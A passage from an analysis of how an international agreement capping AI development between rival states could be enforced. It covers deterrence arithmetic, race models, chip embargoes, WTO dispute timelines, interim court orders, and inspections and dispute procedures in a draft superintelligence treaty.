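Research may also speed up as AI systems take over more of it. Gan assumes that research with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field goes ten times as fast as research with AI that can only automate machine-learning engineering, given the same computing power. At full speed, the first half of the progress between these two levels takes about 15 months and the second half three.

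If faster research let A finish its run in month 12 instead of month 24, retaliation that began after three months would have to cost A $654 billion a year instead of $273 billion to deter it. Retaliation that began after 18 months would come half a year too late.

But faster progress does not always shorten the response window. When Gan doubled the development period from 18 to 36 months, the last date for the agreement barely moved, from month 18.9 to month 19.1. Both versions assume that the follower starts 12 months from catching up. The growth rate of computing power matters much more. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the last date would be month 10.9, the same as with a two-month delay in B's response.

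### Whether the lead would be decisive

A might still be punishable after winning the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive lead is less likely than people who favour racing suppose. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least matches the most capable humans in every cognitive field.

They doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. A country with level-30 AI might dominate a rival stuck at level 15, but probably not one at level 29. To gain such a large lead, it would have to keep its rivals from stealing its models. AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and the fifth would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival falling behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them.

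The usual reply is that AI systems could soon improve themselves so quickly that a small lead would become an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a sudden advance would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. They don't consider any of these arguments conclusive.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for AI to provide a decisive military advantage. The AI would have to improve military capability very rapidly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement or intervene before it was complete. It would also have to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. Both conditions are demanding, and no AI system has met them.

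If A's chance of a decisive capability were 5 per cent instead of 50, the retaliation needed to deter A would fall to $27 billion a year if it began after three months, or $99 billion a year if it began after 18. A major trading partner could perhaps inflict costs on that scale, but would still have to do so before month 24. A lower chance of success therefore makes early retaliation more useful, but a remedy that arrives in month 40 would still be too late.

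A lead may also be fragile for reasons unrelated to the agreement. If A holds back because it expects B's spies to steal the model or B's missiles to destroy the data centre, B's own power is deterring A, and the tribunal adds little. A weaker country without such capable spies or missiles would not have this protection.

Whether A can be deterred depends more on whether its leaders believe in a decisive prize than on whether one exists. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum replied in 2025 that no real race was under way, pointing out that government investment was low and that companies still gave away many leading models. But a government could come to believe in a decisive prize that did not exist, and it would then be just as hard to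 deter.

If a state believed that AI would give it a decisive lead, the threat of a damaged reputation would deter it less, as would the threat of sanctions. Finke assumes that no party acting alone can halt another's AI development, and concludes that the parties would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is most valuable to a state that expects to keep trading with the others, but Finke is unsure whether states with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with states that lack it.

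### Whether shared danger would keep states from racing

A state may need no outside punishment to deter it from racing towards a capability that would probably destroy it. Katzke and Futerman take this view of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and, even if a country's leaders kept control of it, the end of democracy there.

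They therefore reject the prisoner's dilemma and describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Verification could then be far from perfect, and the parties would hardly need enforcement.

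The disagreement with Gan is about whether a state gains more from a successful breakout than from a mutual pause. Gan values the breakout at 3.2 and the pause at 2.5, assuming a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if one country advances alone. If that chance were above 34 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the breakout would be worth less than the pause, and neither country would need deterring. The disagreement therefore depends partly on this probability, which is unknown.

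Katzke and Futerman also give an example that works against their argument. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence and a 10 per cent chance of losing control and destroying humanity. If it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. They propose persuading each side that the other will not build it. They think sanctions would not help much because no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake.

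*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must be for the risk of it to deter a state from racing. In its model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing to superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which harms both states. The paper measures that harm relative to the benefit of winning safely.

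Their formulas give thresholds for two equally capable rivals when the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. If losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the loser could expect 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.8. Trust is harder to establish near parity, where Roussel and colleagues find that both sides are most tempted to race. When one side is well ahead, the leader may pause and the laggard may see a chance to overtake it.

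A trade sanction might matter in the middle of this range. Suppose a loss of control would be exactly as bad as a safe win would be good. Racing against a paused rival is then better than pausing by about 7 per cent of the value of a safe win, so a penalty of that size, about $72 billion for a $1 trillion prize, would offset the advantage. But A would have to be certain of paying it, win or lose, and late retaliation leads A to expect that it won't pay.

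Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government puts the cost above 1.6. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues' model has no repeated moves, so it doesn't describe a state that joins an agreement and decides later whether to break it.

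Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the gloomiest conclusion. Two rivals are close to being able to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and succeeds safely with probability π, giving the state that goes first a prize of V. If it fails, both states suffer a disaster of size D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

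Second: −(1 − π)D

The expected disaster is the same on both sides of the state's comparison, so it cancels out. The state therefore deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that deployment costs $100 billion and has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and that a disaster would cost each state $5 trillion. A state acting alone would deploy only if the prize were worth at least $667 billion, because it would expect to lose from a smaller one. In a race, it would deploy for any prize above $111 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because both states race even though each expects to end up worse off. If the disaster were ten times as costly, the upper limit would rise to about $5.7 trillion, but the lower limit would stay at $111 billion, so the states would be no less willing to race.

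This result depends on Tan's assumption that if a state held back, its rival would deploy instead, with the same risk of disaster. That risk therefore cancels out when the state compares going first with holding back. If nobody would deploy, the state that held back would face no disaster, and the danger would count fully against going first. Tan acknowledges that the model starts with the race already under way.

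In month 0, B has kept to the cap. If A believes this, its own restraint prevents the danger, and the reasoning of Katzke and Futerman applies. If A suspects B of running a secret programme, or expects B to start one soon, it is in the position Tan describes. Slow enforcement makes that suspicion more reasonable, because each side knows the other could break the rules without a timely response. Shared danger therefore helps most while both sides can see that the agreement is working, and least after a breakout, when they would have to rely on the sanctions.

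Tan also doubts that financial penalties alone would deter a state. Even a state that had to forfeit a large deposit might accept the loss in exchange for total dominance, and it might accept trade retaliation for the same reason. His other proposal is to make the prize smaller by promising the loser a share. In the example above, that share would have to be about 45 per cent to make each state wait until deployment was worthwhile for both together. But B would have to trust A to share after A had become too strong to punish, which brings back the problem that sharing was meant to solve.

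### Chips and the long build-up

Besides making a breach more expensive, trade pressure may let B slow the run if A buys its AI chips abroad. Suppose B and its allies cut off the supply in month 3, and this postpones the end of the run from month 24 to month 36. If A still continues, B has 33 months in which to retaliate instead of 21, and the cost needed to deter A falls from $273 billion a year to $170 billion. The same postponement would help even more if retaliation began in month 18, reducing the figure from $988 billion a year to $321 billion.

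Losing access to chips would hurt a laboratory. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, having less computing power is a huge handicap because it makes it harder to run experiments, train larger models and serve many users. Laboratories can partly compensate by using their chips more efficiently, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, likewise finds that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier despite significant shortages of computing power. Luong credits their open approach, in which wide use of published models leads to further improvements.

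Gan's simulations suggest that a cut-off would give B only a little more time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might do, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, which would not make up for a nine-month panel proceeding. Halving the spread of ideas from the leader lengthens it to 14.9 months, so better security at B's own laboratories could achieve more than an embargo. However, Gan's follower gets most of its early progress from the leader, and chips would matter more to a rival that did its own research.

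An embargo's power to deter also depends heavily on who makes the chips and when A bought them. A state that planned to break the cap could stock up before month 0, and an embargo in month 18 would not affect hardware already in its data centres. A supplier that already restricts its exports has fewer further restrictions to threaten. If A or a friendly country makes the chips, B has no supply to cut off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong, starting with severe economic sanctions, and perhaps respond to quite small violations. B could impose such sanctions much more easily on a state that still needed deliveries.

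The build-up can also give B an earlier warning. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres, which other states could easily observe with their own satellites and intelligence. If the agreement made it illegal to build such a site without declaring it, B could bring its case before training began. If construction took 12 months and training took 24, B would have three years between the first breach and A's decisive capability. WTO retaliation would still come too late, in month 40. But a panel would report in month 11 if it met its deadlines, while A was still building, or in month 23 if it took the average time, when A was almost halfway through training.

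This warning may also become less reliable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and distributed training to eventually make large data centres unnecessary for going beyond today's frontier. B would then have to detect the training run directly, without the year's notice that construction gave it.

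## Faster rulings and interim orders

State B would need much smaller sanctions if a tribunal could stop A's training run in its first weeks. The WTO has several faster procedures for special cases, and some other courts can order a state to stop before deciding who is right.

### The WTO's own fast tracks

Article 4.8 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding shortens consultations in urgent cases. The respondent must begin talks within 10 days instead of 30, and the complainant can ask for a panel after 20 days instead of 60. The article's only example of an urgent case is a dispute over perishable goods. Under Article 4.9, the parties, the panel and the Appellate Body must "make every effort" to speed up an urgent case, and under Article 12.8 the panel must aim to issue its report within three months.

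Shorter consultations save at most 40 days. Complainants can normally request a panel after two months but take 5.4 months on average to get one, so the legal minimum doesn't delay most of them. Nobody faces consequences for ignoring the other two provisions. The articles also don't specify who decides whether a case is urgent, and a respondent that benefits from delay is unlikely to agree that it is.

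Cases about prohibited subsidies have firmer deadlines. Article 4.6 of the Subsidies Agreement, reproduced in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires the panel to report within 90 days of when its members and terms of reference are settled. Article 4.12 of the same agreement, which the WTO also publishes as the *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (SCM Agreement)*, halves the DSU's time limits wherever Article 4 doesn't set its own. Consultations last 30 days, and an appeal may take no more than 60. If A and B copied these limits, B could have a binding ruling in about seven months instead of 15.

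Panels have missed these deadlines too. The cotton and Airbus cases both included claims about prohibited subsidies, but the panels took 18 months and almost five years. Both panels also had to examine other kinds of subsidy, and the parties may agree to extend any of the time limits. The special rules worked better once the panels had ruled. The United States got less than four months after the Appellate Body's report to end its Step 2 cotton payments, and Australia got less than four months after the panel's report to withdraw its leather grant. The grace period in ordinary cases averages 10 or 11 months.

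Two governments can also leave the normal procedure by agreeing to arbitrate under Article 25 of the DSU, on a timetable they choose. The European Communities and the United States first used Article 25 in 2001, for a copyright dispute, and had an award in under four months. But they asked the arbitrators to decide only how much harm an established breach was causing.

Since 2020, Article 25 has also been the legal basis for the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), a substitute for the missing Appellate Body. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal, and the parties agree in advance that the award is final, as the University of Michigan Law School explains. The arbitrators have 90 days to issue the award. They can extend the limit only if the parties agree, and the award doesn't need the DSB's approval, according to Regulating for Globalization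 (2020).

The arbitrators have met the deadline so far. Joost Pauwelyn, who sat on the first MPIA appeal, reports in *The MPIA* (2023) that it took 74 days. The case concerned Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The last 20 appeals filed with the Appellate Body had taken 360 days on average, far longer than in its early years. In the second MPIA case, between the EU and China, the WTO circulated the notice of appeal on 24 April 2025, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *EU initiates appeal arbitration in intellectual property dispute, discloses panel report* (2025). It circulated the award 88 days later.

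Pauwelyn describes how the arbitrators saved time. Before Colombia appealed, they sent out guidelines that normally limited each side's main submission to 27,000 words or 40 per cent of the length of the panel report, whichever was higher. The Appellate Body had never set word limits. The arbitrators also asked both sides to consider not challenging the panel's findings of fact. Such challenges had slowed many earlier appeals, and Colombia made none. Six days before the hearing, the arbitrators held a conference to tell the parties which issues they wanted to discuss. The award was 39 pages long, compared with an average of 112 for the Appellate Body's last ten reports.

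But the panels were as slow as before. The EU filed the frozen-fries case in November 2019 and got the award in December 2022 (Pauwelyn 2023, *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*). The dispute with China began in February 2022. According to JD Supra, the panel was established in January 2023 and the award came in July 2025. Each case took more than three years, and the appeal accounted for less than three months of that.

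China belongs to the MPIA and the United States doesn't. In September 2026, Cambodia became the 62nd WTO member to join, which brought the arrangement's coverage to 60.4 per cent of world trade (*EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, The Brussels Times, 2026, citing the European Commission). Because membership is voluntary, the MPIA cannot help against a respondent that prefers no ruling. If A and B wanted fast appeals, they would have to agree to them before either had something to hide.

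### Brewster's preliminary injunction

None of these procedures lets a WTO panel stop a measure while the case is running. Brewster would let panels issue preliminary injunctions, which domestic courts use to make a defendant stop doing something until the trial is over.

The complainant would ask for the order at the start of the panel's hearings. In a domestic court, it would normally have to show harm that no later remedy could repair. Brewster would presume such harm in every WTO case, because a firm that loses a foreign market for several years may close, and because the WTO never compensates anyone for losses suffered during a case. The panel would then compare two expected harms. It would multiply the complainant's injury during the case by the chance that the complainant wins, and the harm to the respondent from suspending its policy by the chance that the respondent wins. If the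 first figure were larger, the panel would order a suspension and set the amount of retaliation that would follow if the respondent disobeyed.

The order would go to the DSB and take effect by reverse consensus, so the respondent could not block it. The respondent would have a reasonable period to comply. If it did not, the complainant could retaliate while the case continued, up to the level of its current harm. If the panel eventually found the policy lawful, it would lift the order.

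Domestic courts also make the plaintiff deposit a bond, which pays the defendant if the order turns out to be a mistake. WTO members don't pay each other damages, so Brewster suggests a losing complainant could instead offer trade concessions for as many years as the injunction lasted.

Brewster's main argument for the proposal is that it puts pressure on the government that committed the breach, whereas damages at the end of the case may fall on its successor. A respondent under an injunction would also lose its reason to drag out the case. The main objection is that a government might face sanctions over a policy that was lawful all along. She accepts this, but thinks such mistakes would probably do less harm than the present system. She adds that the respondent could still keep its policy if it was willing to bear the retaliation.

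In November 2002, during the talks on reforming the DSU, Mexico had already asked WTO members for early or preventive relief. It argued that the system's basic defect was how long an illegal measure could stay in force without consequences, and it also wanted remedies to cover past harm. Members have adopted neither idea.

An injunction against State A's training run would still start late, because a WTO panel doesn't exist until there is a case. Suppose B uses the urgent track and A obstructs every step. B asks for a panel on day 20. The DSB must meet within 15 days, but A can object once, so the panel is established at a second meeting around day 50. A rejects the proposed panellists for 20 days, and the director-general then has 10 days to appoint the panel. B would therefore wait about 80 days before anyone had the power to issue the order. If the panel took two weeks to decide, the DSB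 met ten days later, and A got a month to comply, retaliation could begin after about four and a half months.

That would be a big improvement on month 40. It would barely fit into the 5.1 months that B could spare at the start of Gan's modelled pause, and would not fit into the 1.7 months left after a year. The ceiling on retaliation would still be a problem because Brewster would keep it at the complainant's current harm.

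### Starting the arbitration earlier

Brewster also proposes a more modest change, in which arbitrators would calculate the amount of retaliation while the compliance panel was still deciding whether the respondent had complied. The complainant could start retaliating as soon as the amount was set, but would have to stop if the panel found that the respondent had complied.

She thought the Appellate Body could make this change by interpreting the DSU, without an amendment. It had done something similar in 2008, after the European Communities claimed to have fixed its rules on hormone-treated beef. The Appellate Body held that the United States and Canada could keep their retaliation in place until the proceedings on the new rules were over. The change cannot be made this way now because there is no Appellate Body.

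The change would help B only near the end of its case. Under the treaty's time limits, B could retaliate in about month 32 instead of month 40. On actual averages, if the arbitration still took 17 months, it could retaliate in month 56 instead of month 76. Even if B could retaliate straight after the first ruling, which Brewster doesn't propose, it could do so in month 15 at the earliest and in month 28 on average. A two-year training run begun in month 0 might be over by then.

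### Courts that act before the ruling

Standing courts can move much faster than a WTO panel because their judges are already in office when the request arrives. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can order interim measures if it appears to have jurisdiction, the rights claimed are plausible, and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm to them. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applies a similar test and can also act to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The EU Court of Justice asks whether the applicant has a reasonable case on its face and faces serious and irreparable harm, and then weighs the interests on both sides.

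The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has a procedure, the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, that starts without a judge. The United States needs only a good-faith belief that a Mexican factory is denying workers their union rights. It can then ask Mexico for a review and, on the same day, stop settling the customs accounts for the factory's goods. The goods still enter the country, but the importer doesn't know what the final duty will be.

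| Case | Body | Time from request to first order | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGrand, 1999 | ICJ | 1 day | Arizona executed the prisoner the same day |
| Ukraine against Russia, 2022 | ICJ | 18 days | Russia continued its invasion |
| Southern bluefin tuna, 1999 | Law of the sea tribunal | 28 days | Arbitrators revoked the order within a year |
| *Arctic Sunrise*, 2013 | Law of the sea tribunal | 32 days | Russia let the crew leave by the end of the year, but kept the ship until the next summer |
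| Białowieża forest, 2017 | EU Court of Justice | 7 days | Poland went on logging until the court threatened daily fines |
| Turów mine, 2021 | EU Court of Justice | 84 days | Poland went on mining despite a daily fine |
| General Motors in Silao, 2021 | None (US customs measure) | Same day | Mexico and the United States agreed on a remedy in eight weeks |

LaGrand is the clearest example of a quick order that failed to prevent the harm. Arizona had sentenced Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, to death without telling him of his right to help from the German consulate. Germany went to the ICJ on 2 March 1999, the day before his execution. The next day, the ICJ ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive until the court had decided the case. American officials told the US Supreme Court that such an order wasn't binding, and Arizona executed him. In June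 2001, more than two years after his death, the ICJ settled the law for later cases by ruling that its interim orders are binding. It also found that the United States had broken this one.

The EU Court issued the same kind of order in the two Polish cases, but with different penalties. In July 2017 the court's vice-president ordered a halt to logging in Białowieża, one of Europe's last primeval forests, a week after the European Commission asked for the order. The logging continued. In November the full court warned Poland that it would have to pay at least €100,000 a day if it disobeyed, and Poland largely stopped.

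The Czech government said that Turów, a Polish lignite mine near the border, was draining Czech groundwater. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop mining in May 2021, and in September it added a fine of €500,000 a day. Poland kept mining. The mine fed a power station that supplied several per cent of the country's electricity, so obeying would have cost more than the fine. Poland also refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted about €68.5 million from its EU funds. The two governments settled the dispute in February 2022.

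Poland relied on Turów for electricity and had no such need for the logging, which probably explains much of the difference. A state that believed it was a year away from a decisive AI capability would be in the same position as Poland at Turów. In the earlier example, deterring A's run required retaliation of $273 billion a year from month 3, or about $750 million a day, which is more than a thousand times the Turów fine.

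The tuna case shows the opposite error, restricting a country in a dispute that no court turns out to have the power to hear in full. Australia and New Zealand complained that Japan's experimental fishing endangered a depleted stock. The tribunal admitted it could not settle the scientific dispute, but ordered all three countries to keep their catches to the last agreed levels. A year later, arbitrators decided they had no jurisdiction and cancelled the order.

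The American customs measure suits uncertain accusations because it is easy to undo. If the complaint fails, customs officers close the accounts as usual. In April 2024, ten months after the United States complained about the San Martín mine in Mexico, the first panel to rule under the mechanism decided that it had no jurisdiction over the complaint. Stopping an AI data centre for ten months would do far more damage than leaving customs accounts open for that long. The mechanism also relies on a factory wanting to sell to Americans, so it would not put pressure on a secret government laboratory, which has no customs account.

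### How sure to be before ordering a halt

A court that acts before the end of a case will sometimes stop a lawful activity. Whether it should take that risk depends on the probability p that A is breaking the agreement, the harm H if a breach continues, and the loss C from halting a lawful run.

If the tribunal does nothing, the expected harm is pH. If it orders a halt, the expected cost is (1 − p)C, because the order does damage only when A is innocent. The tribunal should therefore order a halt if

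pH ≥ (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p ≥ C/(C + H)

Brewster's test for injunctions has this form. She takes it from a 1986 US appeals court decision, *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*.

| Harm of a continuing breach, as a multiple of the cost of a wrongful halt | Probability of breach needed for a halt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

When the harm would be ten times the cost, the tribunal can act on a probability of only 9 per cent. That makes the rule attractive for irreversible harm, but a tribunal acting at the threshold would be wrong ten times out of eleven. A government that had stopped ten lawful projects for every illegal one might soon leave the agreement, and the formula omits that risk unless C includes it.

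H should include only the harm that a final ruling could not undo. If A's company is selling an unsafe service, H is the harm to users between now and the ruling. For a training run that might produce a decisive capability, H is close to the whole loss.

The formula also assumes that A obeys. If a guilty A would obey only three times in ten, the order prevents 0.3H on average, and the threshold in the ten-to-one case rises from 9 per cent to 25 per cent. An innocent A is more likely to obey than a guilty one, so when enforcement is weak, interim orders mainly restrict innocent states.

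If the harm is human extinction, which Scher and colleagues consider a real possibility, almost any value of C gives a threshold near zero. The tribunal would have to stop every run that anyone complained about. An agreement would therefore need a minimum standard of evidence that applied however large the alleged harm was.

Shorter orders are easier to justify. Suppose H is ten times the cost of a 90-day halt, and the cost rises in proportion to time. A ten-day halt then costs a ninth as much, and the threshold falls to 1.1 per cent. This works if inspectors can find out within ten days whether the run is legal. Otherwise the tribunal has to keep renewing the order, and the total cost ends up the same as for a 90-day halt.

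### Article XI of the draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, drafted a procedure for disputes of this kind as part of a proposed agreement published in November 2025. Under Article XI, a state with a concern about another's compliance can raise it with that state, the agreement's Executive Council and the head of its technical body. The accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they based the article, allows ten days for an explanation. At the WTO, a respondent has ten days just to answer a request for consultations.

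If the explanation isn't satisfactory, the accuser can ask the Council to take up the matter and order a challenge inspection, an inspection of a suspected site at another state's request. The host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's order. During those hours, other states may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Inspectors could therefore be inside A's data centre about six days after B's complaint, if the Council agreed at once.

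If the Council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring or make A give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend forcible "protective actions", which the draft allows states to take in some circumstances without a ruling. Taking away the hardware would be especially useful to B because it would stop the run instead of penalizing A for continuing it.

The proposed procedure, "measured in hours and days", is meant to persuade states to wait for a ruling before they use force. But it sets deadlines only for the accused state to reply and open the site, not for the Council to decide.

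The voting rule is a bigger obstacle. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and needs consensus for its decisions, including challenge inspections. Either member could therefore block an inspection of its own site or a finding that it was in breach. Accused countries had the same veto under the old GATT, but this agreement is designed to stop something much more dangerous than a tariff.

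*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* written for the general public, avoids this. It has the same deadlines for replies, but its 15-member Council decides most matters, including inspections, by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. With everyone present, eight votes would be enough to send inspectors to A. Either superpower might refuse to join on those terms, which may be why the version by Scher and colleagues gives them so much control. Scher and colleagues write that decision-making power in their version reflects "underlying geopolitical realities".

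Reverse consensus is a possible compromise, under which the inspection or halt would go ahead unless every Council member, including the accuser, agreed to stop it. On a two-member Council, either member could then order an inspection of the other whenever it liked, so a technical body would need to assess the evidence first.

#### Orders from the technical body

Some decisions in the draft don't have to wait for the Council. A state must report any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, including its code and data, before starting it. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. If monitoring later reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can order the state to pause the run.

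This reverses the WTO's order of events for declared runs. A would need permission before starting, so B would not have to win a case to stop the run. But any Council member can still veto the technical body's decisions, and A would not ask permission for a secret run.

#### The evidence and the staff

A ruling within days is possible only if most of the evidence exists before the complaint. The draft would require states to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored building. The public version gives states 120 days to do so. The buildings must be open to inspectors and might, for example, have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport.

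The location of chips matters more than the speed of the judges. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need around a week for a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The same chips would need almost two years to reach the agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, but 1,600 chips, costing perhaps $50 million, would reach it in about a week if the work scaled perfectly. A could then cross the limit during its five days to reply, while the inspectors were still on their way. A run large enough to threaten B would take much longer, since the limit is slightly below the compute used for leading models in 2025.

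To find undeclared chips, the draft relies on satellites and other intelligence, sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. Inspectors could also interview researchers. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, so interviewing a large share of them may be feasible.

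The technical body would need inspectors who can tell from a machine's activity whether it is training a new model or running an old one. They would have to be on call, with security clearance and travel papers. The draft provides for lists of approved inspectors, but it also requires both the accused (A) and the accuser (B) to approve the team. WTO respondents have gained weeks by rejecting panellists, and A could delay an inspection in the same way by rejecting inspectors, unless the list was final before the complaint.

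The tribunal would need duty judges too, with their own technical advisers. MPIA arbitrators, drawn from a fixed pool and supported by borrowed staff, ruled in 74 days, but they had a complete panel report to work from and no disputed facts. A tribunal with a week to decide whether A was hiding a training run would have to find the facts itself, which is the slow part of the work.

### Rivals and secret evidence

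A fast procedure is useful to a state that wants to hurt a competitor. B could accuse A of a breach in order to interrupt a lawful project or see inside A's data centres. The draft forbids inspectors to pass on anything that isn't relevant to the agreement. It also says each state need undergo at most 20 challenge inspections a year, though that still allows more than one every three weeks.

Malicious accusations also make true ones less credible. Suppose that 2 per cent of large projects break the rules, and that B complains about 80 per cent of illegal projects and 10 per cent of lawful ones. When B complains, the probability of a breach is about 14 per cent, which is enough to justify a halt if the harm from a breach is ten times the cost of halting. If B instead complained about half of all lawful projects to slow A down, the probability after a complaint would fall to about 3 per cent.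 The tribunal should then refuse to act on B's complaint alone, even when B is right.

B would have more reason to be careful if it faced a penalty for false accusations. Brewster's substitute for a bond could be adapted for this. Instead of offering trade concessions, B might have to give A extra computing allowance, or shut down some of its own chips for as long as A had been wrongly stopped. If the penalty for an honest mistake were too heavy, B might keep quiet about a real breach, so the rule might apply only if B had withheld or invented evidence.

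An honest accuser may still be unable to share its evidence safely. B's best evidence may come from an intercepted call or a spy in A's laboratory, and B would lose the source by showing the evidence to A. A cannot answer evidence that only the tribunal sees, and the judges have no way to estimate p if B shows it to nobody. Scher and colleagues would have a division of the technical body receive such intelligence and keep it confidential, but the body would also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so if one of those two were the suspect, the other would be foolish to name its source.

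Inspections reduce this problem because secret intelligence then only has to justify a visit, and the inspectors' findings can serve as evidence. This favours a two-step order. The tribunal could first send in inspectors and freeze the run for a few days, even if the evidence is weak. It could extend the freeze to months only with evidence that A could see and dispute.

### What happens if A ignores the order

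A government willing to break the agreement may also be willing to disobey a judge. Russia ignored the ICJ's order to stop its invasion of Ukraine, and the court could not enforce it. Poland obeyed an EU court order to stop logging in the Białowieża forest once it faced a daily fine, but it defied a later order to stop mining coal at Turów because the fine was too small.

The order can help B even if A defies it. If A keeps inspectors out after a 24-hour deadline, other governments learn something about A within a day instead of after years of litigation. B's allies could then cut off chip deliveries while A still needed them, and a court's finding would help persuade governments that doubted B's accusation.

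An interim order could also release B from its own cap, with the treaty allowing B to resume development if A had not opened its site or stopped the run within, say, five days. A could not avoid this response by refusing to pay. But if A was innocent and had refused inspection only to protect its military secrets, the order would restart the race it was meant to prevent.

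## Damages and other remedies for past harm

If no interim order stops a breach in time, State B can only seek a remedy for harm State A has already done, and WTO practice provides none. Governments and trade lawyers have proposed several ways to change this. Most of these proposals would let A escape liability for past harm by complying before a deadline, which would remove much of the deterrent.

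### Proposals to make WTO remedies reach back

Mexico made the most detailed proposal in the DSU reform talks. In the WTO's *Negotiations on Improvements and Clarifications of the Dispute Settlement Understanding* (2002), it estimated that complainants lost an average of close to $370 million per case between the creation of the panel and their first chance to retaliate or get compensation. This estimate excluded one very large dispute over American tax breaks for exporters, which would have raised the average to about $2 billion. Mexico offered three possible start dates for counting the harm: the day the measure took effect, the request for consultations, or the creation of the panel. The total could include legal fees.

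Mexico followed with draft treaty text in the WTO's *Amendments to the Understanding on Rules and Procedures* (2003). The text would have let a complainant keep retaliating after the respondent complied, until the retaliation matched all the harm between the chosen date and the authorisation. It would also have let the complainant retaliate before the grace period ended if the respondent did not comply immediately. A respondent that repealed its measure as soon as it lost would still have owed nothing.

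Members did not agree to this, and Mexico made a smaller request in the WTO's *Improvements and Clarifications of the Dispute Settlement Understanding* (2007). Arbitrators would add only the harm done during the grace period of about a year, and only if the respondent had not paid compensation for it.

The least developed countries asked for more in the WTO's *Negotiations on the Dispute Settlement Understanding* (2002). They pointed out that none of them had ever brought a case, and they proposed compulsory compensation, preferably in money, for all losses since the respondent adopted its measure. Under their proposal, a least developed country that lost a case would have to withdraw its measure but pay nothing. They placed this compensation in the DSU article on missed deadlines, so a respondent that complied on time would apparently still have owed nothing.

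The African Group's proposal in the WTO's *Text for the African Group Proposals on Dispute Settlement Understanding Negotiations* (2003) went furthest. A developed country that lost to a developing one would pay compensation for the whole period from the measure's adoption to its withdrawal. It would also have to report measures it had withdrawn during consultations or in the 90 days before them, and state how much injury they had caused. But the text provides only that the DSB "may recommend" compensation and doesn't extend reverse consensus to that decision, so a respondent might have been able to block it.

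In *Financial Compensation in the WTO*, the trade lawyers Bronckers and van den Broek (2005) propose letting the winning complainant choose between retaliation and money. They object that retaliation hurts the complainant's own importers and consumers, as well as foreign exporters who had nothing to do with the dispute. CUTS, an Indian research group, summarises their proposal in its own *Financial Compensation in the WTO* (2007), saying that they favour a fixed annual sum, perhaps scaled to the size of the economy. The sum would be due no later than the end of the grace period, and they see good reasons to start earlier. GATT members had already discussed financial compensation in 1966, when opponents argued that a "mere panel of experts" should not decide what one government owed another.

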